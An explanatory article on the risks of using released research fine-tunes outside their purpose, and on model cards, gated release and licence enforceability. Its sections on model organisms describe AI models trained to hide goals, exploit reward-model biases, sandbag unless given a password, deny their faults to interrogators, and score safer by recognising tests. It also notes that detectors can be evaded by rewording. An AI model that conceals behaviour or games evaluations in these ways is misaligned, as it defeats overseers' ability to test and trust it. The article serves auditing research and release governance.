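# Using released fine-tuned research models outside their intended purpose

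## What is a research fine-tune, and when is it used outside its purpose?

A research fine-tune is an existing model that researchers have trained further for a research purpose and then published. Some are complete models, and others are small add-ons that only work on top of the original model. Researchers publish them to give others a known fault to practise finding, to flag one kind of text, or to show that a training method works. Many are on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and anyone who downloads one can run it on other data, build it into a product or treat its output as a verdict. A model's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions that its releaser says it was made and tested for. Any other use is outside its purpose, and the results of such use range from good to bad.

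### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by grids of weights (matrices), layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. During training, a program feeds in text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

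Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version takes up as much space as the base. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes a copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a way round this. Their method freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition beside them. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer, W₀ the frozen matrix and h the output, then

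h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A maps x to a short list of r numbers, where r is the rank, and B maps that list back to full width. (The method also multiplies BAx by a fixed constant, which doesn't matter here.) B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base, and any later difference comes from BA. The adapter is the set of trained B and A pairs from all the layers that have one.

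For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

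BA has the same shape as W₀, so anyone can add the two and save the result as one ordinary model, which runs without a separate adapter. The layer adds BAx for every input x, so an adapter trained on a narrow subject is also active on every other subject.

### Cards, licences and use policies

A model card is published with a model and describes how the model was made, its intended use, how it was tested and its limits. The standard Hugging Face template has separate fields for direct use, downstream use and out-of-scope use, each of which reads "More Information Needed" until an author fills it in. A licence sets the legal terms for using and redistributing the model's files. An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a developer forbids or restricts. The licence published with Meta's *Llama 3.2 1b* makes Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement.

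These documents often set conflicting terms for a research fine-tune, because it inherits terms from more than one source. MuVeraAI's *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* adapter is for research use only because of the access terms on its training data, although its base model has the permissive Apache-2.0 licence. Microsoft's *HARC* adapters are under the permissive MIT licence, but the merged version built on a Llama model falls under Meta's terms. Whether any of these terms bind someone who downloads the files is a legal question, separate from whether the model does the job well.

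### Three kinds of research fine-tune

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault, so that they or others can study the fault or try to detect it. The name comes from biology, where a fruit fly or a mouse stands in for something harder to experiment on. A recent example is compass-group-tue's *nemotron-6-traits*, an adapter for a 49-billion-weight model from Nvidia. Its makers trained it on synthetic documents describing how AI safety tests are typically built. They wanted to show that a model can score as safer because it has learned what tests look like, without having seen any test questions.

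A detector is any model, adapter or probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) trained to flag one kind of text or behaviour. OpenAI released one in 2019 alongside GPT-2, an early text generator, to distinguish GPT-2's output from web text. Introspection adapters have a related purpose. They make fine-tuned versions of one base model describe what they learned in fine-tuning.

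The remaining kind demonstrates a training method or a specialist skill. HARC demonstrates a method of tying a model's internal signal for "this is harmful" to its internal signal for "refuse", which is meant to make the model harder to trick. It comes in separate versions for two base models and adds about 1% to the number of weights. xcyuan's *HAG-Qwen2.5-VL-7B-RU* demonstrates a skill. It is meant to take a still outdoor photograph from a walker's point of view and produce guidance about hazards for people with visual impairments. Somebody might mistake it for a product because that sounds like one.

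### Five ways of leaving the intended use

A user can go outside a model's intended use by giving it new inputs or a new task, attaching it to a different base model, relying on it against people it was never tested against, or using a research tool to make real decisions.

One way to use a model outside its purpose is to give it a new kind of input. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was about 95% accurate in a test on 5,000 samples from the largest GPT-2 model and 5,000 passages from the web. A teacher who pastes in an essay to see whether ChatGPT wrote it is asking nearly the same question about very different text, so the 95% figure does not apply. Hugging Face staff, who wrote the detector's model card, strongly advise against using it this way to accuse students. Performance can drop a lot even when the new inputs seem similar to the old ones. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)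 cites earlier work in which leading safety filters lost as many as 20 points of F1 when applied to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

Suppose a company notices that nemotron-6-traits refuses more harmful requests than its base model, and installs it as a safer chatbot. The inputs might be ordinary chat, but the model has a new task, because it was made to expose a flaw in safety tests and is now being used to protect users. Its makers warn that the higher refusal rate is not an improvement in safety. Part of it comes from the model recognising a test-like situation, so that part may disappear outside tests.

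**A different base model.** An adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights. On a different base model its matrices may not fit, and even if they do, the corrections were not made for those weights. *LoRA-X* (2025) points out that this easily comes up when the developer updates the base model or a user wants a smaller version of it. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested moving an adapter from a Qwen model to a Llama model. On a set of hard school science questions, the Llama model scored 68.4% alone, 68.2% with the adapter crudely resized to fit, and 70.7% with the adapter converted by the paper's method. An adapter trained on the Llama model directly reached 70.8%. But over the whole study, which covered four models on four tests, 13 of the 16 converted adapters moved the score by less than half a percent from where it started. A converted adapter that does nothing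 would give much the same result, and in a detector that could mean never raising an alarm.

OpenAI tested its detector on GPT-2 samples that nobody had reworded to get past it. Once the weights are public, a spammer can run a draft through the detector, change some words, and repeat until it passes. OpenAI's researchers raised this risk when they released the detector. A detector that is accurate on unaltered samples can be close to useless on text from people who are trying to avoid being caught.

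A research model is also used outside its purpose when people rely on it for real decisions. The model, inputs and output may all be the same as in the research, with only the consequences differing. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who built a model to predict prison terms for scientific purposes and did not mean courts to use it. The playbook warns of a standing danger of "mission creep" from modelling a phenomenon to supporting decisions about it, and argues that it is better not to take on such a task at all. Whether or not such research should be done, an error rate that is acceptable in a paper can be intolerable in court, where an error can add months to someone's sentence.

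Several of these changes often occur together. A school that punishes students based on the GPT-2 detector's output is using it on new inputs, from students with a motive to evade it, to make a decision with real consequences. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called the general mistake the "portability trap", which is failing to see how a technical solution designed for one social setting may mislead in another.

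### Reading one card: HarmThoughts-3B

HarmThoughts-3B is a detector from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Its model card, *Llama 3.2 3B HarmThoughts LoRA Adapter* (ishitakakkar-10), describes a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The detector takes a user's request and one target sentence from a reasoning trace, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and assigns the target sentence one of 16 labels. Ten labels mark harmful steps, such as "Refusal Suppression", where the trace acknowledges a reason to refuse and overrides it. Three mark steps that favour safety, and three are neutral.

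The stated purpose is research on safety-related behaviour in reasoning traces. According to the card, the output is not a calibrated probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the sentences scored at 90% deserve the label. A user could extract a score, since a language model computes a probability for every word it might produce next, but would have no grounds for reading it as the chance that the label is right. By the end of training, the loss had fallen to 0.016, which works out to a typical probability of about 98% on each piece of the correct answer. However, this figure comes from sentences the model had seen repeatedly. The training file repeated many of its 45,630 sentences to make 162,899 examples, and the program went through the whole file twice. Near-certainty on those sentences is therefore little evidence of how reliable the scores are on new ones.

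The output is a label that describes what one sentence does inside a piece of reasoning. It is not a general moderation decision, because it does not establish whether the final answer is harmful, whether the user meant harm, or whether to block anything.

The card gives no accuracy results. The project has result files for a Llama 3.2 3B classifier, but they do not record which adapter produced them, so ishitakakkar-10 declines to attach them to the published file. The paper by Kakkar and colleagues links to this file and reports 77% accuracy for its 3B model. That figure probably describes the published file or a close variant of it, but it is not a confirmed measurement of that file. The descriptions differ in at least one respect, since the paper's limitations section says its models treat each sentence independently, while the card describes prompts that include the neighbouring sentences.

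Suppose the match holds anyway. The 77% would still be a narrower figure than it sounds:

- About 39% of all sentences in the data carry a single label, for supplying harmful technical knowledge, so a program that always gave that label would score about 39%. Refusal Suppression accounts for 296 sentences out of 56,931. When every label counts equally, the 3B model's score (macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.64. The best ready-made model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 0.56.
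- The correct answers come mostly from another AI. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set with those as examples. Kakkar and colleagues checked that both sets had similar proportions of each label, which does not show that any given sentence got the right one. Accuracy here mainly means agreement with Claude.
- Claude saw the whole trace when it chose a label, and the adapter sees at most five sentences. This matters because a remark that something is illegal counts as a safety-preserving step before a refusal and as a harmful one, an empty disclaimer, before compliance. The evidence for which it is may lie outside the adapter's view.
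- Some test questions may have leaked into training. The card counts 814 training prompts and 204 test prompts, 1,018 in all. That is the number of traces in the paper, which lists only 916 different prompts. If the split went by trace, the adapter may have trained on one model's response to a question and been tested on another's response to the same question.

The most serious gap for practical use is in the choice of data. Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces already rated harmful or partly harmful, from four openly available models, and 69% of the sentences are labeled harmful. Because the adapter never trained on a trace rated safe, its false positive rate on ordinary reasoning, the share of harmless sentences it would wrongly flag, is unknown. It may well be high, because sentences giving technical steps usually helped someone do harm in the training data but usually don't in ordinary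 material such as a chemistry student's homework.

A reader can learn from the card what the file is, which base model it needs, what it was trained on and what its maker thinks it is for, but not whether it works, because the card reports no evaluation of it. Someone could probably rebuild the test set with little effort, since the dataset is public and the card records how the project divided it. Scoring this exact file on the test set's 11,301 sentences would give the first accuracy figure for this specific adapter, though only on harmful traces. A company hoping to monitor everyday traffic would still have to collect harmless traces and count the false alarms.

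## How do researchers decide what to release, to whom and with what warnings?

For the most part, the people who trained the model decide whether to upload the weights, whether to require a form before download, and what to write on the model card. Since 2018, researchers and conferences have developed customs for these choices, first about documentation and then about access. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, follow them unevenly.

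### From warning labels to a checklist

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages. They worried that people were discovering a model's errors only after it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The card has fields for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope field on warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a notice that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

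Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to name any technology that people might confuse with the model, and to recommend a better choice if one exists. This is good advice for a model organism, because people are most likely to confuse it with its own base model, and the card can direct them there. But they were writing for developers whose models would be put to practical use, and their two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. A model organism is meant to be studied, so almost everything people normally do with a language model is out of scope. Some developers do write exclusions that broad. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes cards that rule out production use because the models are solely for research.

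NeurIPS (2021), a leading machine learning conference, drew on model cards when it introduced a checklist for authors to complete with each paper. By 2022 it was suggesting gated release as one way to reduce harm. Users of a gated model must accept terms or get approval before downloading its weights. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for language technology conferences, gives authors nearly the same suggestion.

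In question 11 of its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk for misuse. Its examples of such material are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, and its examples of safeguards are usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. The organisers admit that effective safeguards are hard to provide, add that many papers don't need them, and ask for a good-faith effort. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors delete the checklist, but generally not if they answer "no". The conference publishes the answers with accepted papers, so authors have to take a public position on safeguards but don't need to adopt any.

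Someone releasing a model organism could honestly answer N/A to the checklist's question about misuse, since a chatbot that flatters people would be hard to use as a weapon. It is more likely that somebody will use the model by mistake, believing it is an ordinary one. Two other checklist questions are more relevant to that risk. The one on broader impacts mentions unintentional misuse, and the one on new assets covers documentation of a model's training, licence and limitations. An author who took both seriously would end up writing a decent model card.

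NeurIPS also expects authors whose main contribution is a new model to give others some way to access or rebuild it. In its Code of Ethics, it asks for both controlled use of risky models and access to weights and code so that outsiders can examine them. Authors can do both, because the checklist guidance allows them to limit access to registered users. Under the Code of Ethics, authors should also state intended use and limitations in the licence. This is a step towards making intended use a legal term, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had treated it as information for the reader.

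### Release and access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued against treating models as simply open or closed, and set out six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, or some part of the developer's own staff can't either.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.
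- **Hosted:** people use it through a website or app on the developer's servers.
- **Cloud or API access:** people send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune the model remotely.
- **Downloadable:** people can take the weights away.
- **Fully open:** the training data, code and other components are available too.

Developers can gate a model, limiting it to approved users, whether it is hosted, offered through an API or downloadable. Gating works best when the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can then revoke a user's access. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models, since an approved user can send the files to anyone, but still considers it useful because it adds a barrier to sharing. Weights kept on a server can also leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after Stability AI first offered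 it as a hosted model.

Most research fine-tunes on Hugging Face belong at the downloadable level, or close to fully open when the training data comes with them. However, not everyone who can download a model can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can do anything with it). They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and software) and utility (such as which languages a model handles). They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta model that anyone may download, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors costing about $200,000 in total.

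The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuned model. An adapter for a 70-billion-weight model may be a download of about 3 gigabytes, but a user also has to run the base model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for working memory, which makes 168 gigabytes, or three 80-gigabyte processors at roughly $25,000 each. Most people would rent them. A 14-billion-weight model needs about 34 gigabytes and fits on one processor. A researcher who publishes a small version alongside a large one therefore gives more people access, including graduate students and careless users, without changing the release terms.

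Access also changes after release. If a company offers a downloadable model through a chat window, people with no technical skill can use it. The researcher who decided to release the model may have expected its users to be other researchers with their own hardware.

### What alignment researchers publish

Anthropic trained a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to have a hidden goal, and four human teams then investigated it in what the company called an auditing game. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. In December 2025, a group that included people from the original project rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable Meta model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on synthetic documents about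 52 of these biases, then trained it to exploit them, and finally trained it to conceal that it was doing so.

One model with one fault is a narrow test for an auditing method. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. All the models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

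The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built models for a different auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained some models to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests, by doing badly unless the prompt contained a password. It trained others as harmless decoys, and a blue team then had to tell the two kinds apart.

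Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. cds-jb's *spillover-em_sycophancy*, an adapter for the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B, is a small example of a model made to study this spread. The table gives the release terms for these models and for nemotron-6-traits, the adapter trained on descriptions of safety tests.

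| Model organism | Weights and access | Stated purpose | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original auditing-game model | Not public | Trial of auditing methods by human teams | Published account of the training and the game |
| Llama replication of that model | Open download, with training data | Testbed for auditing methods | Announcement explains the hidden goal in full |
| AuditBench | Open download, with training data and code | Benchmark for auditing methods | Paper describes every behaviour; no licence tag on one adapter's file page |
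| Sandbagging models | Open download, with selected transcripts | Stand-ins for future models that conceal abilities | Paper discusses their limits as evidence |
| spillover-em_sycophancy | Open download | Measuring how far one behaviour spreads to nearby topics | Card's title identifies a model organism |
| nemotron-6-traits | Open download | Showing that safety scores can mislead | Card rules out deployment, twice |

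Judging by their makers' descriptions, none of the public releases in the table restricts who can download it. The releases differ mostly in what a person can learn from the download page.

The nemotron-6-traits card is the most careful. In it, compass-group-tue name the intended users as researchers and evaluators studying how models respond to tests. They add a line headed "Not intended for deployment" and repeat the point in a disclaimer at the end. But the web page opens with commands for running the model as a server, so someone following it from the top could have the model answering requests before reaching the first warning.

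The account that holds the auditing models, auditing-agents, is much harder for an outsider to interpret. In June 2026 it had 154 models and 53 datasets on Hugging Face, and its owners had left the profile's interests field blank. Each model's name abbreviates how it was trained. Someone who knows the project can tell that "qwen_32b_transcripts_only_then_redteam_low_animal_welfare" is a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on chat transcripts to have a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare, and then trained against attempts to expose it. Anyone else could take it for a model that is good at animal welfare questions. Other names end in "emotional_bond" and "contextual_optimism", which an outsider could also mistake for useful features.

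Some released models come with incomplete documentation. In September 2025 the file page for auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* listed an adapter and a README but no licence tag. According to a commercial host that offers the model for chat, the card for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-reward-wireheading*, another 70-billion-weight model organism that uses the PRISM-4 name, reads "More Information Needed" in most sections.

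A blank model card is a bigger problem for these models than for most, because asking the model won't supply the missing information. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama replication against an automated interrogator until its confession rate fell almost to zero, and the AuditBench models had similar training. This makes them realistic targets for auditors, but it also leaves ordinary users entirely dependent on documentation. The AuditBench paper describes all 14 behaviours, but someone who finds one of the models through a search may never open the paper.

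The sandbagging models need a different warning, because a user without the password may get a deliberately weakened model. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points better on some test when given its password. The decoys, which the paper calls "benign" only in the sense that they don't sandbag, aren't good ordinary assistants either. They could score up to five points lower than the models they came from, and the red team could give them odd habits such as switching languages or piling up double negatives.

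Researchers also have a scientific reason to withhold some information temporarily. For the test to be blind, the blue team couldn't know which models were which or how the red team had trained them. Once the models and their descriptions are public, anyone who wants to run a blind test has to hide the names and model cards from the investigators, and the auditing-agents names alone reveal the answer. Publishing after the game, as the UK team did, protects the experiment and still gives later users the warnings.

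Anthropic's original model is the only one in the table with withheld weights, but it is weak evidence that researchers hold back model organisms because they consider them dangerous. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so it could not have released the complete fine-tuned model without giving away Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders could not have used an adapter without the base model. When members of the same project had a downloadable base model, they released the fine-tuned model and the training data.

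### The case for open weights

If a company reports that its auditing method found a hidden goal in a model nobody else can access, other researchers have to take the report on trust. Sheshadri and colleagues said they built their replication because the original model had been useful for evaluating auditing techniques, and they thought the field would progress faster if more such models were public. Two questioning methods that had occasionally worked on the Claude version almost never worked on the Llama one, and public weights let other researchers investigate why.

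Sharing models also makes researchers less likely to accidentally bias a test in favour of their own method. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed retraining a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected fault. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that fault should learn the behaviour sooner than a clean model would. They first tested the method on model organisms they had built themselves, though researchers who build their own targets can end up with ones that suit their method. They then tested it on seven AuditBench models built by others, and it distinguished all seven from the base model. The seven were not a random sample, because Kane and colleagues used preregistered criteria to select the models that showed their behaviour most clearly, but this was still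 a better test than using only their own models. All seven were the 14-billion-weight versions that the AuditBench team had published alongside the larger ones.

Requiring approval for access would probably have worked just as well for a single project like that of Kane and colleagues, who could presumably have filled in a form. But as requests accumulate, someone has to answer them for years after the paper is finished, possibly after leaving the institution. Approval also lets the releaser decide who may check the work. Solaiman raises this concern about gating in general, and it is particularly awkward when the applicant wants to show that the releaser was wrong. A form that grants access automatically avoids most of these problems.

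The remaining argument for openness is that the added risk is small. A person can do little with an AuditBench model that they couldn't already do with the base model. For models trained on transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an adapter in a single pass over 6,000 conversations per behaviour, half of them ordinary chat. Someone with bad intentions could do the same, or could download one of the thousands of text models that other people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. One of the 14 behaviours, a habit of defending inanimate objects, also has no obvious criminal use.

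This argument works for people who mean harm, because they have alternatives, but not for someone who downloads a model organism by mistake. That person would never have trained a model to flatter or invent citations, so in their case the release accounts for all of the risk. The argument also depends on how capable today's base models are. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that cheaper fine-tuning would on balance make malicious use easier, though they accepted that the models of 2023 were not much help with their example, a chemical attack. Publishing the training data as well as the weights lets others train the same fault into stronger models later. This hardly matters for flattery, but if the fine-tuning taught a dangerous skill, the data could matter more than the weights.

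### The case for gating or withholding

Researchers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The makers of a model organism already know about its main fault, but they may discover another after release. They can then correct the model card and remove the files from their own page, but existing copies will still work.

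Releasers keep control of a model they host, but they can't take back a gated download once an approved user has the files. A gate that collects contact details at least lets them send a warning. Hosting, though, rules out much of the research that model organisms are for, because investigators often need to read a model's internal activity or retrain part of it. A host could support some of this work remotely. Kane and colleagues think existing remote fine-tuning services could be adapted to run their method without handing over the weights.

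Casper and colleagues also worry about long supply chains, in which one group modifies a model, another modifies the result, and a harmful behaviour enters unnoticed. Adapters make that easy. Chan and colleagues describe work that combines separately trained fine-tunes of one base model to get the abilities of both. The AuditBench models are sums of two adapters, one for the behaviour and one for concealing it. Somebody assembling a model from parts could add a third adapter without knowing what was in the first two. Kane and colleagues also depended on easy reuse, so a releaser can't remove the danger by making the files harder to reuse without losing part of the benefit.

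Confusion with ordinary models seems the most serious concern for the releases in the table, because it requires no malice and the makers have done the least about it. A better model card would take an afternoon to write and take nothing away from researchers, but it would only help people who read it. The nemotron-6-traits page shows how easily a user could start the model before reading the card.

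A simple gate would work better here. As Solaiman objects, people determined to have the model can get round a gate on downloads, but someone who has mistaken it for a normal chatbot has no reason to try. One sentence before the download, telling the user that the model was trained to have a hidden fault and to deny it, would probably prevent most such mistakes on the original page. The gate could grant access immediately, without anyone having to approve the request. It would not help people who find a copy elsewhere.

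### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides overlap. The UK AI Security Institute published the sandbagging models, and several of its staff are among Casper's co-authors. Those co-authors also value openness and list the independent research it allows. However, they write about powerful general-purpose models, and some of their concerns apply to a narrow adapter more than others. No released file can be recalled, but the risk that a model will give people dangerous new abilities depends on what the fine-tuning added.

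Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. People who favour open weights find that a model organism adds little when compared with the base model and the fine-tunes already in circulation. Supporters of gated access instead compare open release with a restriction that keeps unsuspecting users from stumbling on the model. Both comparisons can be accurate because they concern different users.

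People also disagree about who is morally responsible when a model is used in a way its releaser warned against. Solaiman cites a survey in which language technology researchers split about evenly on whether developers are responsible for the misuse of systems they release. If a clear warning passes responsibility to the user, an open download with a good model card is enough. Otherwise, the releaser has a reason to accept some inconvenience to prevent foreseeable mistakes.

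Little evidence exists about actual use, though it would narrow the gap. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track where open models go and what people do with them. The nemotron-6-traits page showed 19 downloads in a month, which suggests a small audience but doesn't show whether it consisted of researchers. Until there are better figures, the case for withholding a fine-tune is strongest when it gives people an ability that the base model lacks, because the argument that release adds little risk then fails. Withholding models that merely flatter, sandbag or hide an opinion would hinder researchers considerably, while a plain model card with an automatic click-through would add almost no work for them.

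## Do licences and use policies bind the people who download a model?

A click-through warning stops people from using a model by mistake, but it is less clear what stops someone who has read the warning and wants to go ahead anyway. If the only obstacle is a line on the model card such as "for research use only", the researchers who wrote it would probably struggle to enforce it in court, at least in the United States. Laws on medical devices, personal data and AI still apply to what people do with a model, whatever its licence allows.

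### The terms on popular models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence and 376 (75.2%) had "safety-specific fields", but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

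That last figure probably makes the cards look better than they are. It seems to come from a keyword search whose terms include ordinary words such as "capabilities", "ecosystem" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count as covering chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because "capabilities" is a search term for that category. The category ranked second out of twelve, with 256 models. Chae and colleagues also found that cards that do discuss safety often give only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what was tested or when the safeguards fail.

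Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card. They fitted several kinds of curve, and none explained even 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01). Who made the model mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. A high download count is therefore no sign that somebody has written down the risks. The sample includes only the top 500 models, though, so we can't tell from it whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones, such as the little-used adapter nemotron-6-traits, which falls far below that cutoff.

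Most of the licences don't limit what people use the model for. Permissive open-source licences covered 307 of the 500 models, and 223 of those were under Apache 2.0. Another 89 had custom licences that include use restrictions, like Meta's for Llama, and 17 of Google's Gemma models had a separate use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for the 96 Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count.

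The remaining 75 models have no explicit licence. Normally that would make them the most restricted of all, because an author who grants no licence has given nobody permission to copy the work. But this holds only if somebody owns a copyright in the weights.

### Why a "research only" line may not bind

Suppose a university group publishes an adapter, tags it Apache 2.0 and writes "for research use only" on its model card. A company then builds the adapter into a product. The group could sue for breach of contract if the company agreed to a contract, or for copyright infringement if the group owns a copyright.

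The contract claim would depend on whether the company ever agreed to the restriction. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe how a US federal appeals court recently sorted online terms. Terms are enforceable if users have to click to accept them ("clickwrap"), but not if they merely appear somewhere on the site ("browsewrap"). A notice beside a button saying that users accept the terms by continuing falls somewhere in the middle. A sentence on the card of an ungated model looks most like browsewrap, because visitors can download the model without scrolling down to the sentence, and programmers can fetch the files by name without opening the page.

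A click-through gate would therefore help the university group legally as well as practically. Meta already has one on its official Llama downloads. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from another site may not have agreed to any terms.

Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a licence, but Henderson and Lemley think model weights are unlikely to qualify for it in most cases. US copyright protects what a human author has created. Researchers choose the training data and the method, but a program sets the value of each weight. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a long set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

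Copying a compiled computer program is infringement, even though the program, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, and weights have no human-written original. They also conclude that the human contribution to a model trained to take a particular political viewpoint is at least as remote as when somebody types a prompt. The same reasoning may apply to model organisms, which might seem to have a better claim to copyright than most models because their makers set out to produce one specific behaviour. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent either way.

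Open-source licences depend on whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyright law forbids copying a program without permission, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions, so a person who breaks the conditions is infringing. If there is no copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them and can ignore the conditions. The software that comes with a model is probably protected, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

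A contract may not let the university group enforce its terms where copyright doesn't, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. This rule is called preemption, and US courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court upheld a ban on commercial use of a database. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought it was trying to create a private version of copyright over them. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to be most likely to defeat bans on competing with the developer and least likely to defeat narrow bans on harmful uses. A "research only" term is closest to the non-commercial restrictions they discuss, whose enforceability depends heavily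 on which court hears the case.

The group has also contradicted itself. Apache 2.0 gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable licence to copy, modify and distribute the work. It sets conditions for redistribution, such as keeping the notices, but none about purpose. Chae and colleagues conclude that it leaves no room for restrictions on use, and the company could reasonably argue that it relied on the licence tag. (They also cite Section 9 of the licence as showing that users need not accept it. That section is actually about warranties offered by people who redistribute the work, but the argument doesn't need it.)

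This conflict arises when the fine-tune's own page has both an Apache tag and a research-only line. An Apache-licensed base model does not cause it by itself, because section 4 of the licence lets people who modify a work put different terms on their modifications. MuVeraAI was therefore free to restrict its adapter to research. Its restriction has a different weakness, because it comes from the training data. The data's access terms bind whoever accepted them, but a person who downloads the adapter has made no agreement with the data's owner.

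Even if a restriction is valid, the group has to find out that somebody has broken it, and the publisher of downloadable weights sees little more than a download count. The group would also have to show what it had lost, which is hard when it was giving the adapter away. Henderson and Lemley found that model creators had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce such terms, even though there had been apparent violations. For example, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models, although the licence explicitly prohibits military use.

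### When a restriction might hold

Henderson and Lemley accept that a court could still enforce some terms against a user who actually agreed to them, particularly specific bans on harmful uses. For example, they suggest that a ban on impersonating real people protects privacy rather than controlling copying, which gives a court a reason not to treat it as a copyright restriction in disguise.

Preemption is an American doctrine. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database with no copyright or database protection could still restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. A European court might therefore be more willing to enforce a research-only contract over weights, but it would need to find that the user had accepted the contract.

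Adapters complicate this further because the user also needs the base model. A company that downloads Llama from Meta's official page to run a research adapter has to click to accept Meta's terms. It then has a fairly conventional agreement with Meta but may have none with the researchers. Meta's policy bans various harmful uses but doesn't restrict anyone to research. That restriction is in the researchers' terms, which are less clearly binding.

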